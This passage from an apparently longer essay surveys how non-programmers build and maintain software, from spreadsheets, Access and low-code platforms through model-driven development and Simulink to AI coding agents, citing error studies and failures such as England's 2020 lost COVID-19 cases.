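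Spreadsheet users edit formulas directly, so there is no generated code to read. Recalculation is dependable, and an impossible calculation, such as division by zero, shows an error value in its cell. Any trouble in changing a spreadsheet later therefore comes mostly from the formulas and data people put into it.

*Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming*, a report from the technical publisher O'Reilly, credits Excel's success to its grid. People often need only the sum of a column, and the grid lets them think in rows and columns without writing loops. It also handles layout, which is tedious in most programming languages.

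Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) forecast that 90 million people would use computers in American workplaces in 2012, and that over 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases. About 13 million would describe themselves as programmers, but fewer than 3 million would be professionals. The 55 million is an upper limit on the number who program, since it includes people who only type lists. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of research on non-professional programmers, distinguishes them from professionals by goal. Professionals are paid to ship and maintain software over time, while an accountant or a secretary writes a program to get some other job done.

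### Cards, forms and databases

HyperCard, which Apple included free with new Macintosh computers from 1987, also found many users who were not professional programmers. They built "stacks" of cards with text, pictures and buttons, and could write short scripts in near-English, such as "go to next card". Teachers made lessons with it, and two brothers used it to make the best-selling game *Myst*.

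Visual Basic, which Microsoft released in 1991, let people draw a window on the screen and then write BASIC code for each button or box, such as code that runs when the user clicks it. Microsoft also put a version of the language into Excel, where users could record or write "macros" to repeat a series of steps.

Microsoft Access (1992) kept a small database in one file together with its queries, data-entry forms, printed reports and any Visual Basic code. It would have suited Ruth's sports club well. To record an emergency phone number, she would add a field to the table and drag it onto the entry form. All her earlier changes, including her rule about parents, would stay in place. She would still have to remember every report and export that needed the new field, and so would whoever looked after the file when she moved away.

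### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Researchers have studied spreadsheets much more closely than the other tools, mostly by counting errors. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) collects seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The auditors found errors in 24 per cent of 367 spreadsheets, but 273 of those spreadsheets came from a single 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require an extra tax payment. In the audits from 1997 onwards, 91 per cent of 54 spreadsheets had errors, even though two of the larger audits counted only major errors or results that were at least 5 per cent out. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises a later, larger version of Panko's collection, in which 94 per cent of 88 spreadsheets contained at least one error. In the 43 spreadsheets with figures for the share of wrong cells, the average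 was 5.2 per cent.

These percentages are weak evidence about spreadsheets in general, because auditors rarely choose spreadsheets at random. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) concluded that the studies differed so much in their definitions, methods and samples that nobody could yet estimate accurately how common errors were or how much harm they did.

Experiments avoid part of the difficulty because the researchers know the right answer. In the experiments Panko collected, about a thousand people built spreadsheets from written problems. Errors appeared in 51 per cent of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. In one experiment, 35 per cent of undergraduates' spreadsheets were wrong, compared with 24 per cent of those built by business students with at least 250 hours of experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only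 17 experienced students, so experience may help somewhat.

Even a low error rate per cell makes an error likely in a large spreadsheet. If each cell has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error in *n* cells is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, that gives about 40 per cent for 50 cells and 87 per cent for 200. Assuming independence overstates the risk, because people copy formulas and any errors in them. In an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, the average error affected ten cells. If the same 1 per cent of wrong cells came in blocks of ten, a 200-cell spreadsheet would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing an error.

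Amateurs are not unusually careless, but they test their work less than professionals do. According to Panko, professional programmers make a mistake in roughly one line in 20 to 50, but they spend about a third of their effort on formal testing, which leaves errors in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines. Spreadsheet users seldom test. They are also too confident. In one experiment, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10 per cent, but 86 per cent of participants had made one. People who check a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, catch only about half of the errors. In some experiments, 86 per cent of spreadsheets built by people working alone had errors, compared with 27 per cent of those built by groups of three.

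Some errors arise only after the spreadsheet is finished. A user may type a number over a formula without realising it. The number is right that day, but it does not update when the inputs change, so people who open the file later see a wrong result. A survey of one Australian mining company found overwritten formulas in about 30 per cent of its spreadsheets. Excel can lock cells that contain formulas, but surveys found that half or fewer of spreadsheets used this protection.

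When investigators published the e-mail of the energy company Enron after its collapse, they also released thousands of its spreadsheets. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) analysed 15,770 of them. Of the 9,120 that contained formulas, 24 per cent had at least one cell showing an Excel error value. This doesn't measure how many spreadsheets gave wrong answers, because some people leave error values in place deliberately, and a mistaken formula that produces a plausible number shows no error value. In 1995 an accountant at the fund manager Fidelity left the minus sign off a loss of $1.3 billion, and the spreadsheet treated it as a gain.

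The Enron files are more useful as evidence about later changes. In 931 of them, at least one formula showed "#REF!", which usually means that somebody deleted a cell it needed. By the most lenient of three thresholds, 28 per cent of the files with formulas had too many constants typed inside formulas, like the tax rate in forty places, and about 22 per cent had long chains in which each formula depended on another. Most chains were only a few steps long, but one formula depended on a chain of 1,205 cells scattered over the sheet, and anyone who wanted to change it safely would have had to trace them. The functions were simple, since three quarters of the spreadsheets with functions used only the same 15.

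### From private tool to office system

A spreadsheet with such chains often starts as one person's private calculation. A 1991 study that Panko cites covered all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organisation. The organisation rated 46 per cent of them important or very important, and people used 59 per cent at least monthly. In another survey, 42 per cent of 256 spreadsheet developers said their chief executive was the highest-ranking user of the results.

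Colleagues usually start using a spreadsheet when they get a copy of it. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found 51,572 Excel attachments in the Enron archive but only 16,189 different files. Some of the duplicates came from the same message being in several mailboxes, but each recipient could then edit a separate copy. About a tenth of the e-mails had a spreadsheet attached or mentioned one, often to discuss errors or updates. If two people improved their own copies, somebody had to combine the changes by hand.

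Hermans and two colleagues also interviewed staff at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, for a 2011 study. Spreadsheets there stayed in use for about five years on average, and each had about a dozen users. Staff most needed help understanding a spreadsheet when one employee handed it to another, when an auditor had to check it, or when programmers had to replace it with ordinary software. In each case, somebody without the author's understanding of the spreadsheet had to work out from the cells how it worked.

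The handover does not always happen. Experienced staff who prepared the Hobart Cup, a Tasmanian horse race over 2,400 metres, knew that their spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After they left, nobody applied it, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres too short. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) includes this among 121 public spreadsheet failures since 1995. It is a small, clear example of what Naur described, because the file survived intact and the missing knowledge had been in people's heads.

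Errors can also persist after everyone has forgotten how they arose. A mistake in a spreadsheet that specified the ventilation of Edinburgh's new children's hospital went unnoticed for eight years. Officials then judged the finished building unsafe to open, and fixing it cost £16 million. Thorne and Collins drew their cases from a list of "horror stories" that a spreadsheet-risk group collects from the press, so the list contains hardly any little-noticed failures and no successes. The list shows how a spreadsheet can go wrong with age, but not how often that happens.

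### The missing COVID-19 cases

The best-documented recent failure involved professional developers, but it went through the same stages as an amateur's spreadsheet. In September 2020, commercial laboratories in England sent COVID-19 test results to Public Health England (PHE) as plain text files. According to the BBC news report *Excel*, PHE had set up an automatic process that gathered the results into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system. That system supplied data for the public statistics and for NHS Test and Trace, which asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to stay at home.

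Public Health England's developers had chosen XLS, an Excel file format from 1987 that holds about 65,000 rows. Its 2007 successor holds 16 times as many. Each test result took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process left off any cases beyond that.

Testing was growing fast, and on the night of Friday 2 October PHE discovered the gap. Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that the daily figures had omitted 15,841 positive results over eight days. The BBC put the number of positive results reported in that time at 50,786. Everyone who tested positive had been told as usual, but nobody had started to trace the contacts of the missing cases. PHE transferred the cases within hours, and Test and Trace added 6,500 hours of tracing over the weekend. To keep the process going, PHE split the data into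 smaller files.

Officials disputed part of this account. Baroness Harding, who ran Test and Trace, told a committee chairman in a letter published by UK Parliament that an old format had not caused the problem. She wrote that the system had not uploaded some Excel files because they exceeded their "file size threshold". She did not say what the threshold was or who had set it. PHE told a news agency that an Excel file had reached its maximum size during an automated process. The row limit of XLS would explain all this and fits the BBC's figures, but whole files may have gone missing rather than the last rows of each. In both versions, a step that had worked for months failed when the data grew, and nobody received a warning.

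Researchers disagree far more about the consequences. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, compared areas that the error had by chance hit harder with those it had hit less. Infections and deaths later rose more in the harder-hit areas, and the paper's *Non-Technical Summary* attributes more than 125,000 infections and 1,500 deaths to the delay. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes …*, used individual records to compare 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracing finished three days later on average in the delayed group. Among the non-household contacts of people whom the original cases had infected, 7.9 per cent caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9 per cent in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

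The second study covered only the contacts that people reported, and deaths were too rare for it to detect a small difference. But the estimate of 125,000 extra infections implies about eight for each delayed case, which is a lot for a three-day delay. Cases were also rising at different speeds in different regions before the delay, so comparisons between areas can mislead. The true harm was probably well below the larger estimate.

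The system's owners already knew it would not last. Hancock told the Commons that it was a "legacy" system and that its replacement was being built (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 5th October 2020*, 2020). The decision to upgrade it was made in July, and PHE awarded the contracts in August, according to BreakingNews.ie. Yet Harding's letter dates the use of these systems only to the start of the pandemic, so the improvised tool was little more than half a year old when Hancock called it legacy.

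### Rescue, rewriting or abandonment

Splitting the files kept the program running without a redesign. Geneticists also needed a workaround, because Excel turns certain gene names, such as SEPT1, into dates. In 2016, researchers examined 35,175 spreadsheets published with scientific papers and found many corrupted names. In 2020, the committee that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid the problem. The users adapted to the software because no single laboratory could change how Excel behaved for everyone.

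Rewriting is more expensive, because programmers first have to find out what the old file does. Williams, the Formula One team, ran its car-building process from an Excel workbook with 20,000 cells until 2025, when it switched to purpose-built systems. Thorne and Collins praise the team for recognising, before the workbook caused a public disaster, that it had become critical. Williams had a strong reason to pay for the replacement, but an office with a similar workbook and a smaller budget may patch it for years.

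Abandonment leaves the least evidence, since people rarely write about a spreadsheet they have stopped opening. Vendors can also abandon the tools that programs depend on. Apple stopped selling HyperCard in 2004, and the Intel Macs it sold from 2006 could not run it. Owners of HyperCard programs had to rebuild them in something else or keep an old machine. Microsoft's 2002 successor to Visual Basic was so different that many existing programs needed substantial rewriting to move to it. Microsoft ended support for the old version's programming tools in 2008. The finished programs still run on Windows, but changing one means finding someone who still has the old tools and knows the language.

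### Low-code platforms

Low-code platforms are the modern successors to Access. *Low-Code Programming Models*, a survey of the techniques behind them, says their users range from professionals to "citizen developers", who have little programming training but know the work the application is for. On a commercial platform such as Mendix, OutSystems or Microsoft's Power Apps, the user defines tables, drags fields and buttons onto screens, and sets out rules as diagrams or short formulas. The platform stores these as a model in its own format. Mendix runs a program that reads the model and carries it out, while OutSystems generates C# code from the model and compiles it. To change the application, the user edits the model and publishes it again.

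A vendor that runs the application on its own servers takes over some of the maintenance that earlier amateurs could not manage. It can update the operating system, repair security faults and adapt the screens to new browsers without asking the user to do anything. Everyone also uses the same copy, so the application does not split into versions as Enron's spreadsheets could.

But the customer depends on the vendor more than an Excel user does. A Power Apps customer can export an application, but only Power Apps can run it. Salesforce, another large platform, lets customers download their configuration as text files, which are useful as records but do nothing without Salesforce. OutSystems has offered departing customers the generated C#, which leaves them, like the firms that converted their 4GL systems, with code that no person wrote.

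Vendors have closed some of these products. Google announced in January 2020 that it would shut App Maker, its low-code tool for business customers, and the applications built with it stopped working a year later. Google said that customers could not move them directly to another platform. Amazon shut down Honeycode, another low-code platform, in February 2024. Customers could keep their data but had to rebuild their applications' logic elsewhere.

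A more everyday problem is that the ready-made parts do not quite fit what people need. A 2021 study by Md Abdullah Al Alamin and colleagues analysed nearly 5,000 posts about nine low-code platforms on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. More than 40 per cent of the questions concerned customisation. Questions about making a form react to what its user does were both the most viewed and the hardest, and about three quarters of them had no accepted answer. The sample leans towards people who already program and are stuck, because someone whose application fits the templates has no reason to ask. Even so, the finding matches O'Reilly's judgement that templates are easy to use but finite. The clients who wanted yellow and red rows on their wizard-made forms were asking for this kind of customisation.

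An application can also do everything its builder wants and still be unsafe. In August 2021 the security firm UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records through Power Apps portals, which are public websites that use data from Power Apps tables. A portal could offer a list of records both as a web page and as a feed for other programs. Anyone who found the feed could read every record in the list unless the builder had also switched on a setting called table permissions. The data included vaccination appointments and job applicants' social security numbers, and the organisations included American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself.

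Microsoft first replied that the portals were working as designed, and its documentation did describe the setting. It later switched table permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool for checking old ones. UpGuard sells security services and benefits from publicity, but Microsoft's change suggests that the default was a bad one. A citizen developer who looked at the finished website would have seen only the pages that the public was supposed to see. Ordinary spreadsheets can also expose data that their makers overlook. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a routine request for information with a spreadsheet whose forgotten tab disclosed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 of its officers and staff.

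### Programs that nobody else would have written

No professional team was available to build most of the programs that non-programmers made for themselves, though critics often compare them with software that such a team would have built and tested. Suppose a clerk spends 20 minutes a week copying figures from e-mails into a report. A program that does this saves about 17 hours a year. If the clerk can build it in five hours, it saves that much time within 15 weeks. A professional who must first learn the task, then write, test and support the program might need 40 hours, and few managers would approve that. *Low-Code Programming Models* recommends low-code for such jobs, where automation saves time but not enough to justify professional work. It adds that the task should follow rules and have few exceptions.

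The realistic alternative is therefore to do the job by hand, and people who copy figures by hand make mistakes too. Panko reports error rates of about one in 200 even for tasks as simple as flipping a switch. Unlike a tired clerk, a spreadsheet with a faulty formula repeats the same error every week, but someone who finds the fault can correct it permanently.

Many of these programs never need much maintenance. Panko notes that plenty of spreadsheets are small throwaway calculations. A budget for one conference, a seating plan or a quick comparison of loans is needed for only a few weeks. If a similar need arises next year, the same person can build a new one in an afternoon. Naur would have advised starting again for much larger programs too. The same is true of many of the applications that people who cannot program now get by prompting an AI.

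It does not cover a program that other people have started to use and that now informs an important decision. Nobody decides when that happens, and the program's author may be the last to notice. Thorne and Collins recommend that organisations find the spreadsheets on which decisions depend, give each one an owner, and check it according to the importance of the decision rather than the size of the file. In Hobart, the race could have been run at its full distance if the spreadsheet had had an owner responsible for writing down the correction.

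## Did model-driven development move maintenance from code to models?

The people who set out the Hobart Cup lost a correction that had existed only in their former colleagues' heads. Professional programmers lose the same kind of knowledge when they turn a design into efficient code. To keep it, Balzer, Cheatham and Green (1983) proposed in *Software Technology in the 1990's* that programmers should stop repairing code. They should instead maintain the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and derive the program from it again after every change.

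### Maintaining the specification

The three worked out the idea with two colleagues in a study for the US Air Force, *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983). They traced the cost of maintenance to a "fundamental flaw" in the way people developed software. Programmers kept the finished code but not the steps that led to it or the reasons for them. Whoever changed the program later had only the optimised code. Optimising had spread information around the program and replaced simple ideas with complicated but faster ones.

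Suppose the specification of the invoicing program defines a customer's debt as the sum of the unpaid invoices. Adding up thousands of invoices every time a clerk opens a customer's record would have been slow in 1983. The programmer stores the debt as a number and updates it whenever an invoice, payment or credit note arrives, so one line of the specification has become code in at least three places. If the firm decides that disputed invoices should not count, the specification needs one more word, but somebody has to find every piece of code that reads or changes the stored number.

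Under the proposal, the developer would write the specification in a formal language that a computer could run. The specification would run slowly, but users could try it before anyone optimised it. The developer would then choose a series of transformations, such as "store this sum and keep it up to date". The software assistant would apply them and record each one with the reason for it. When the specification changed, the assistant would replay the series, and the developer would replace only the steps that no longer worked or no longer gave a fast program. Green and colleagues expected this to take a small percentage of the original effort. If every transformation preserved the meaning of the specification, the new program would also match the specification, with no need for separate tests.

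The proposal would have met the first condition for ignoring generated code, since people would edit only the specification. The recorded reasons would also have preserved part of what Naur called the theory of a program. A newcomer could have learned from them why the program stores the debt, but not why the firm defines debt as it does, unless someone had recorded that too.

Green and colleagues deliberately left out two abilities that AI code generation now attempts: writing production-quality code from a specification without a developer's guidance, and turning an informal description into a formal specification. The plan was still very ambitious, because it envisaged programs of over a million instructions and the assistant was supposed to help with everything from requirements to project management. In a report on the project's 1989 conference, the Rome Air Development Center, the Air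 Force laboratory that sponsored the work, still described what the mature assistant "will provide".

### Model-driven architecture

The best-known later attempt came from the Object Management Group (OMG), an association of hundreds of organizations that sets software standards. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, its members voted in September 2001 to base their standards on model-driven architecture (MDA). MDA is one version of model-driven development (MDD), in which developers maintain a formal model as the source and a generator writes most of the code from it.

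OMG already had a standard for drawing models, the Unified Modeling Language (UML). Lecturers at the University of Edinburgh list three uses of UML: sketches on a whiteboard, illustrations in documents, and drawings from which a tool generates code, the only one of the three that is MDD.

OMG's *MDA Guide Version 1.0.1* (2003) promised that a machine-readable design would make maintenance "much simpler". It called generating code from models "just another level of compilation" and compared the step to Fortran. OMG's white paper *Developing in the MDA* also promised longer-lasting software and lower maintenance costs. OMG was mainly concerned that companies kept having to move their programs to new technology, which it blamed on the trade press announcing a new "hot technology" every 18 months.

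MDA therefore splits the model in two. The platform-independent model describes what the system does without mentioning the underlying technology, and should stay the same when that technology changes. The platform-specific model adds the details of one technology, such as a particular kind of Java server. A mapping made up of rules and templates turns the first model into the second. Where the rules leave a choice, an architect marks elements of the first model, which OMG compared to writing on a transparent sheet laid over a drawing. A tool can also record which elements of the first model became which elements of the second.

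### One class from model to code

In UML a class is a box with a name, a list of data and a list of operations. In the invoicing program, an invented but typical example might go like this:

1. An analyst draws a class called Invoice. It has a number, a date of issue and an amount, and one operation, isOverdue. A line connects it to the class Customer. This is the platform-independent model.
2. An architect marks the class as an "Entity", something that the system must store permanently.
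3. The generator applies its rule for entities. For Enterprise JavaBeans, a popular Java technology when OMG wrote its guide, one class becomes three. InvoiceHome creates and finds invoices, Invoice lists the operations that other programs can call, and InvoiceBean does the work. This is the platform-specific model.
4. Templates turn the three classes into Java text.

The part of the template that handles each piece of data in InvoiceBean might be:

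```
public abstract «type» get«Name»();
public abstract void set«Name»(«type» value);
```

For the date of issue, the generator fills in the gaps and writes:

```
public abstract Date getIssued();
public abstract void setIssued(Date value);
```

AppWizard filled in templates in much the same way, but programmers ran it only once. In model-driven development, when the firm wants to record a delivery date, the analyst adds one line to the Invoice box and runs the generator again. The generator then adds the matching lines to two Java classes and a column to the database.

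The model also helps when the technology changes. In 2006 a new version of Enterprise JavaBeans let programmers write a stored class like Invoice as one ordinary Java class instead of three. A firm that had written 200 such classes by hand had to rewrite each one to benefit, but a firm with a model could replace the templates and regenerate them all.

The operation isOverdue is harder. The diagram gives its name but not its rule, which might be that an invoice is overdue 30 days after issue unless the customer has agreed other terms, so the generator can write only an empty operation. UML has other diagrams for behaviour, and some tools add an "action language" for rules like this one, but writing in an action language is programming, as writing IEF's action diagrams was. If the team writes the rule in Java instead, it has to maintain both the model and the code.

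### Round-trip engineering

If a programmer types the rule into the generated InvoiceBean, the next run of the generator may delete it. Protected regions and the generation gap design can preserve the rule, but they do not update the model when the programmer also adds a due date to the Java class. Some tools therefore offered to update the model to match the edited code, an approach called round-trip engineering. The blog post *What's still wrong with code generation?* (2008) traces the trouble to people editing the code while still editing the model.

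Updating a model to match edited code is difficult partly for mathematical reasons. A generator is a function that turns a model into code. After somebody edits the code, the tool has to find a model that would generate the edited version. No such model may exist, because the generator's templates lay out code in only one way and the programmer may have written something else. There may also be several such models. UML distinguishes an invoice that owns its items, so that deleting the invoice deletes them, from an invoice that merely refers to items that exist independently. In Java, both may be a field containing a list. A tool that reads the code has to guess which was meant, and its guess then becomes part of the model.

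Languages such as C++ are good at expressing all the details of an implementation, as an essay on the website Modeling Languages points out. Even a perfect tool for recovering models from code would have to keep or omit those details. A model that includes them is as hard to read as the code, but nobody can regenerate the program from a model that leaves them out.

Models usually fall out of date because programmers make urgent repairs in the Java without opening the modelling tool. After a dozen such repairs, people are afraid to run the generator. The diagrams in simple CASE tools fell out of date in the same way. InfoQ's *8 reasons why MDE fails* criticises generators that helped with the first build but not with managing the software afterwards.

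A team can avoid this by correcting the templates instead of the generated code, but only if it controls them. *Industrial Adoption of Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2013) reports an interview with someone whose company did not control its templates. The company had to edit the generated code directly, and then needed a new procedure to track the edits.

### What companies gained

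Mohagheghi and Dehlen, in *Where is the Proof?*, reviewed what companies had published about MDD between 2000 and June 2007. They found 25 papers, of which 20 described the experience of a single project and only seven reported on completed projects. Companies compared development with and without models in only a few small studies:

| Company | What it compared | Result with models |
|---|---|---|
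| Middleware Company | Two teams building the same application | 330 hours instead of 507.5 |
| WM-Data | Two developers rebuilding part of a business application, against earlier data | 24 per cent more productive |
| WesternGeco | 24 developers doing tasks both ways, of whom 8 finished | No difference |
| Enabler | Two developers building one module twice | 27 per cent less productive, or 10 per cent after allowing for immature tools |
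| France Telecom | Work on five units, against effort without models | 20 per cent more productive in design and 69 per cent in coding |

The Middleware Company did its study for Compuware, which sold the modelling tool, and did not examine maintenance. France Telecom's developers both wrote and changed their units, but the review gives no separate figure for the changes. France Telecom's gains also leave out the effort spent on its tools, which took about one person-year to create and another 0.4 to maintain. If the tools cut the effort on a project by a quarter, the company would have had to use them on work that would otherwise take about five and a half person-years to recover that effort.

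Motorola had the most experience, with more than 15 years of MDD and millions of lines of shipped code. It estimated that its developers were two to eight times as productive, though it had no common baseline for these figures, and that it could generate 65 to 96 per cent of the code, depending on its type. It also reported that developers often corrected a fault 30 to 70 times faster when they found it in the model. That last figure is the closest the review comes to measuring maintenance, but it mixes the benefit of working on a model with the benefit of finding faults early. Mohagheghi and Dehlen concluded that there was too little evidence to generalise. They also found that companies had seldom managed to move their models between platforms, which was OMG's main aim, because the tools worked only with particular platforms.

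A group at Lancaster University began with case studies of three firms. In *Model-Driven Engineering Practices in Industry*, Hutchinson, Rouncefield and Whittle (2011) concluded from these that organisation and management mattered more than technical factors. For *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*, Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield then surveyed 450 people who worked with MDD and interviewed 22 more from 17 companies. Reported changes in productivity ranged from a 27 per cent loss to an 800 per cent gain, but most companies seemed to gain 20 to 30 per cent. Training and reorganisation could easily cancel out that gain.

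The companies that did well mostly worked in one field, such as cars, printers or financial products, and already employed people who understood it. They wrote small languages for narrow, well-understood jobs, sometimes in as little as two weeks, and generated only the parts of a system that suited these languages. They rarely used plain UML to generate whole systems. In one company the developers gradually sorted their system into simple parts, which they generated, and complex parts, which experienced programmers wrote. This helped them understand the system's structure much better. The interviewees all thought that MDD made it easier to define such a structure explicitly, and Whittle and colleagues considered this a larger benefit than the generated code. Their best example is a printer manufacturer where software had been delaying new models but no longer did after ten years of MDD.

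Other companies did worse. Developers tended to resist when senior managers imposed MDD. One firm insisted on a commercial tool that did not suit its way of working, and its developers altered the generated code and bypassed the tool when they had to. A large software consultancy had used MDD successfully for clients in particular fields, but thought it was too unlikely to succeed on its own varied work.

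The survey can show what successful companies had in common, but not how many companies tried MDD and dropped it, because everyone surveyed already worked with it. Burden, Heldal and Whittle (2014), in *Comparing and contrasting model-driven engineering at three large companies*, summarise the interviews in similar terms: languages made for the company's own field, a clear business case, and commitment at every level.

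For these companies, MDD moved part of the maintenance into models but also gave them new things to maintain. In 2009 and 2010 Whittle and colleagues interviewed 19 people from 18 companies that used it. Most were very successful with MDD, yet all had built their own tools, heavily adapted bought ones or spent a lot of time working around them. One interviewee warned that the cost of sustaining a home-made language keeps growing until it "becomes eventually unacceptable", because the language needs its own upkeep, tools and training. Another described small languages that grew more and more complex, while teams shared the templates without version control. So the theory a newcomer must acquire covers the models, the generator and the handwritten code.

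OMG still advertises MDA successes, including mission software for the F-16 fighter and a bank payment system that handles two million transactions a day. But most programmers ignored MDA. Modeling Languages' *Why model?*, by an advocate of modelling, calls UML and MDA "the Emperor's new clothes", though it also names credible tools that generate software from general-purpose models, including Mendix, which markets this approach as low-code.

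### Simulink and SCADE

MDD did best among engineers who design controllers for cars, aircraft and trains. Many of them use MathWorks's Simulink, which is a dataflow language like LabVIEW. Its wires carry quantities that vary over time, such as a car's speed.

For a simple cruise control, an engineer draws a block that subtracts the car's speed from the speed the driver has set. One wire multiplies this error by a constant, another adds up the error over time, and a final block combines the two into a throttle setting. The engineer connects the diagram to a second one that imitates the car, runs both on a desk computer and watches what happens on a simulated hill. When the result looks right, a generator writes C code for the car's own computer, along these lines:

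```
error = set_speed - speed;
total = total + 0.01 * error;
throttle = 0.5 * error + 0.1 * total;
```

The car's computer runs these lines a hundred times a second. Suppose the simulation shows that the car overshoots its set speed after a long, steep hill. On the hill it could not keep up even at full throttle, so the total kept growing, and it takes time to shrink again. Control engineers call this wind-up. The usual remedy is to stop the total from growing while the throttle is at its limit, which the engineer does by adding a few blocks and running the generator again. Reading the C code would hardly have helped to find the fault, since each line does what the engineer intended.

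Whittle and colleagues interviewed ten people in a new Volvo Cars unit that was starting to generate code for electric propulsion from Simulink. An industry standard had already determined the choice of tool, and the interviewees valued diagrams that the system architect, the engineer and the tester could all read. One said the software was not "rocket science", since it took in a few signals and made a few decisions. The engineers could leave the C code alone, but they had to know something about the generator and learn new design rules, because it did not always handle readable diagrams well.

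Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers of Level A software, whose failure could bring down an aircraft, must normally review the source code and test it against detailed requirements. If the code comes from a generator, they can avoid much of this by showing that the generator is trustworthy. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, and its strictest level applies to generators that write Level A code. According to the trade magazine New Electronics, developers who use a generator qualified at this level need not review the generated code or write low-level tests for it.

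SCADE, which the French company Esterel Technologies developed and the American company Ansys now sells, has such a generator, called KCG. Ansys supplies the evidence an aircraft maker needs to qualify KCG at the strictest level. The German testing organisation TÜV has certified a version of it for safety software in industry, railways and cars. Ansys (2013) gives the cockpit displays of the Airbus A380 as an example of work done with SCADE. An ordinary compiler still has to translate KCG's C code, so Ansys also offers a representative sample of such code for customers to test with their own compiler.

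When code must be certified, the cost of using generated code depends largely on whether the generator is qualified. Whittle and colleagues report a government project in which the cost of certifying the code rose eightfold because commercial generators had written inefficient, hard-to-read code. With a qualified generator, nobody would have had to certify the code by reading it.

MathWorks' own generator does not have the same standing. New Electronics reported that QGen, AdaCore's rival generator for Simulink, would be the only one with a qualification kit at the strictest level. Users of MathWorks' generator can still get their software certified, but they have to check the output. *BAE Systems Delivers DO-178B Level A Flight Software on Schedule* describes a team that generated 200,000 lines of Level A code for a business jet and doubled its efficiency. *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates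 Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based Design* describes a team that cut testing time by two thirds. Both are MathWorks' accounts of satisfied customers, and both concern new software. However, some of the saving on tests should recur with each later change, since engineers can rerun the simulations on the altered model.

Simulink and SCADE come closer to meeting the three conditions than any other source code generator described so far. Engineers edit the model and keep handwritten code in separate blocks. The translation is dependable, and SCADE's supplier has to provide evidence of that. Most faults appear in simulation, where engineers see them in terms of the model. The weakest point is how long the translation will remain available, because an aircraft may fly for 30 years and its maker has to keep the old version of the generator working or qualify a new one.

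The users are also trained engineers, and control engineers were drawing block diagrams long before they had software to run them. Simulink turned a notation they already used into a program, as Fortran had done for scientists. Business had no such notation, which is one reason MDD did less for business software.

A qualified generator also does not make the model itself easy to understand. An engineer may have settled on the cruise control's constant of 0.5 after weeks of test drives. A successor who wants to fit the same controller to a heavier car will find the number in the diagram, but will learn where it came from only if the engineer left a note beside the block or is still available to ask.

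## How does AI code generation differ from the earlier tools?

Every tool described so far limits its users to a list of questions, a special language or a kind of diagram. An engineer who wants to fix wind-up in Simulink, for example, has to know which blocks to add. Today's AI code generators accept ordinary English and can also read the program the user wants to change. They rely on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and source code to predict what text should come next.

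### What a coding agent does

A chatbot can answer a request with a piece of code, but the user has to put it in the right place. A coding agent works directly on a project's files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the process into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The LLM outputs a request to search the files or open one, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. The LLM then chooses the next step, such as editing a file or running the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the cycle continues until the model determines that it has finished or needs more information.

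Suppose Ruth, who looks after the sports club's membership program, gives her problem to an agent. The club still wants an emergency phone number for every member, compulsory for those under 18, and Ruth wants neither to lose her 40 lines nor to hunt for the 12 places by hand. With an agent, this invented example might go as follows:

1. The agent searches for the email address, an existing field, and opens the files that use it.
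2. It adds lines for the new field and leaves Ruth's 40 lines alone.
3. It finds her rule that members under 18 need a parent's name, and extends the rule to the emergency number.
4. The project has no tests, so the agent writes one that changes an existing member's number and reads it back. The test fails, because the agent forgot the instructions for updating existing members. It adds them and the test passes.
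5. It lists its changes, which Ruth can read or simply accept.

An AI agent could add a column to the exported spreadsheet in a few minutes. But suppose it put the column next to the email address, shifting every later column by one. Ruth had arranged those columns in the order the national federation wants. The agent could see the order but not the reason for it, because Ruth had not written it down, and no test checks what happens when the federation receives the file.

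### Vibe coding and agentic programming

In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the name "vibe coding" for accepting an AI's code changes without reading them (post on X, reprinted in Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding*, 2026). He described accepting every change, pasting error messages back without comment, and asking for random changes when the model could not fix a bug. The code had grown beyond what he could easily follow, which he considered "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A month later, in a reply that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy said he rarely went that far and more often still looked at the code.

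Fowler defines vibe coding as building an application by prompting an LLM, trying out the result and prompting for changes, without looking at the code. Many professionals now have LLMs write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Fowler calls this agentic programming, and regrets that many people use "vibe coding" for both. Even if the software is the same, Ruth is vibe coding if she tries the new form and accepts the changes without reading them, and doing agentic programming if she reads them first. Fowler would limit vibe coding to disposable programs whose few users understand the risks.

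### AI beside the earlier tools

| | Wizards | 4GLs | Low-code platforms | Model-driven development | AI code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user supply? | Answers to fixed questions | A statement of the report, query or screen wanted | Tables, screens and rules, put together from ready-made parts | A formal model, and often some handwritten code | A request in ordinary language, usually with the existing code |
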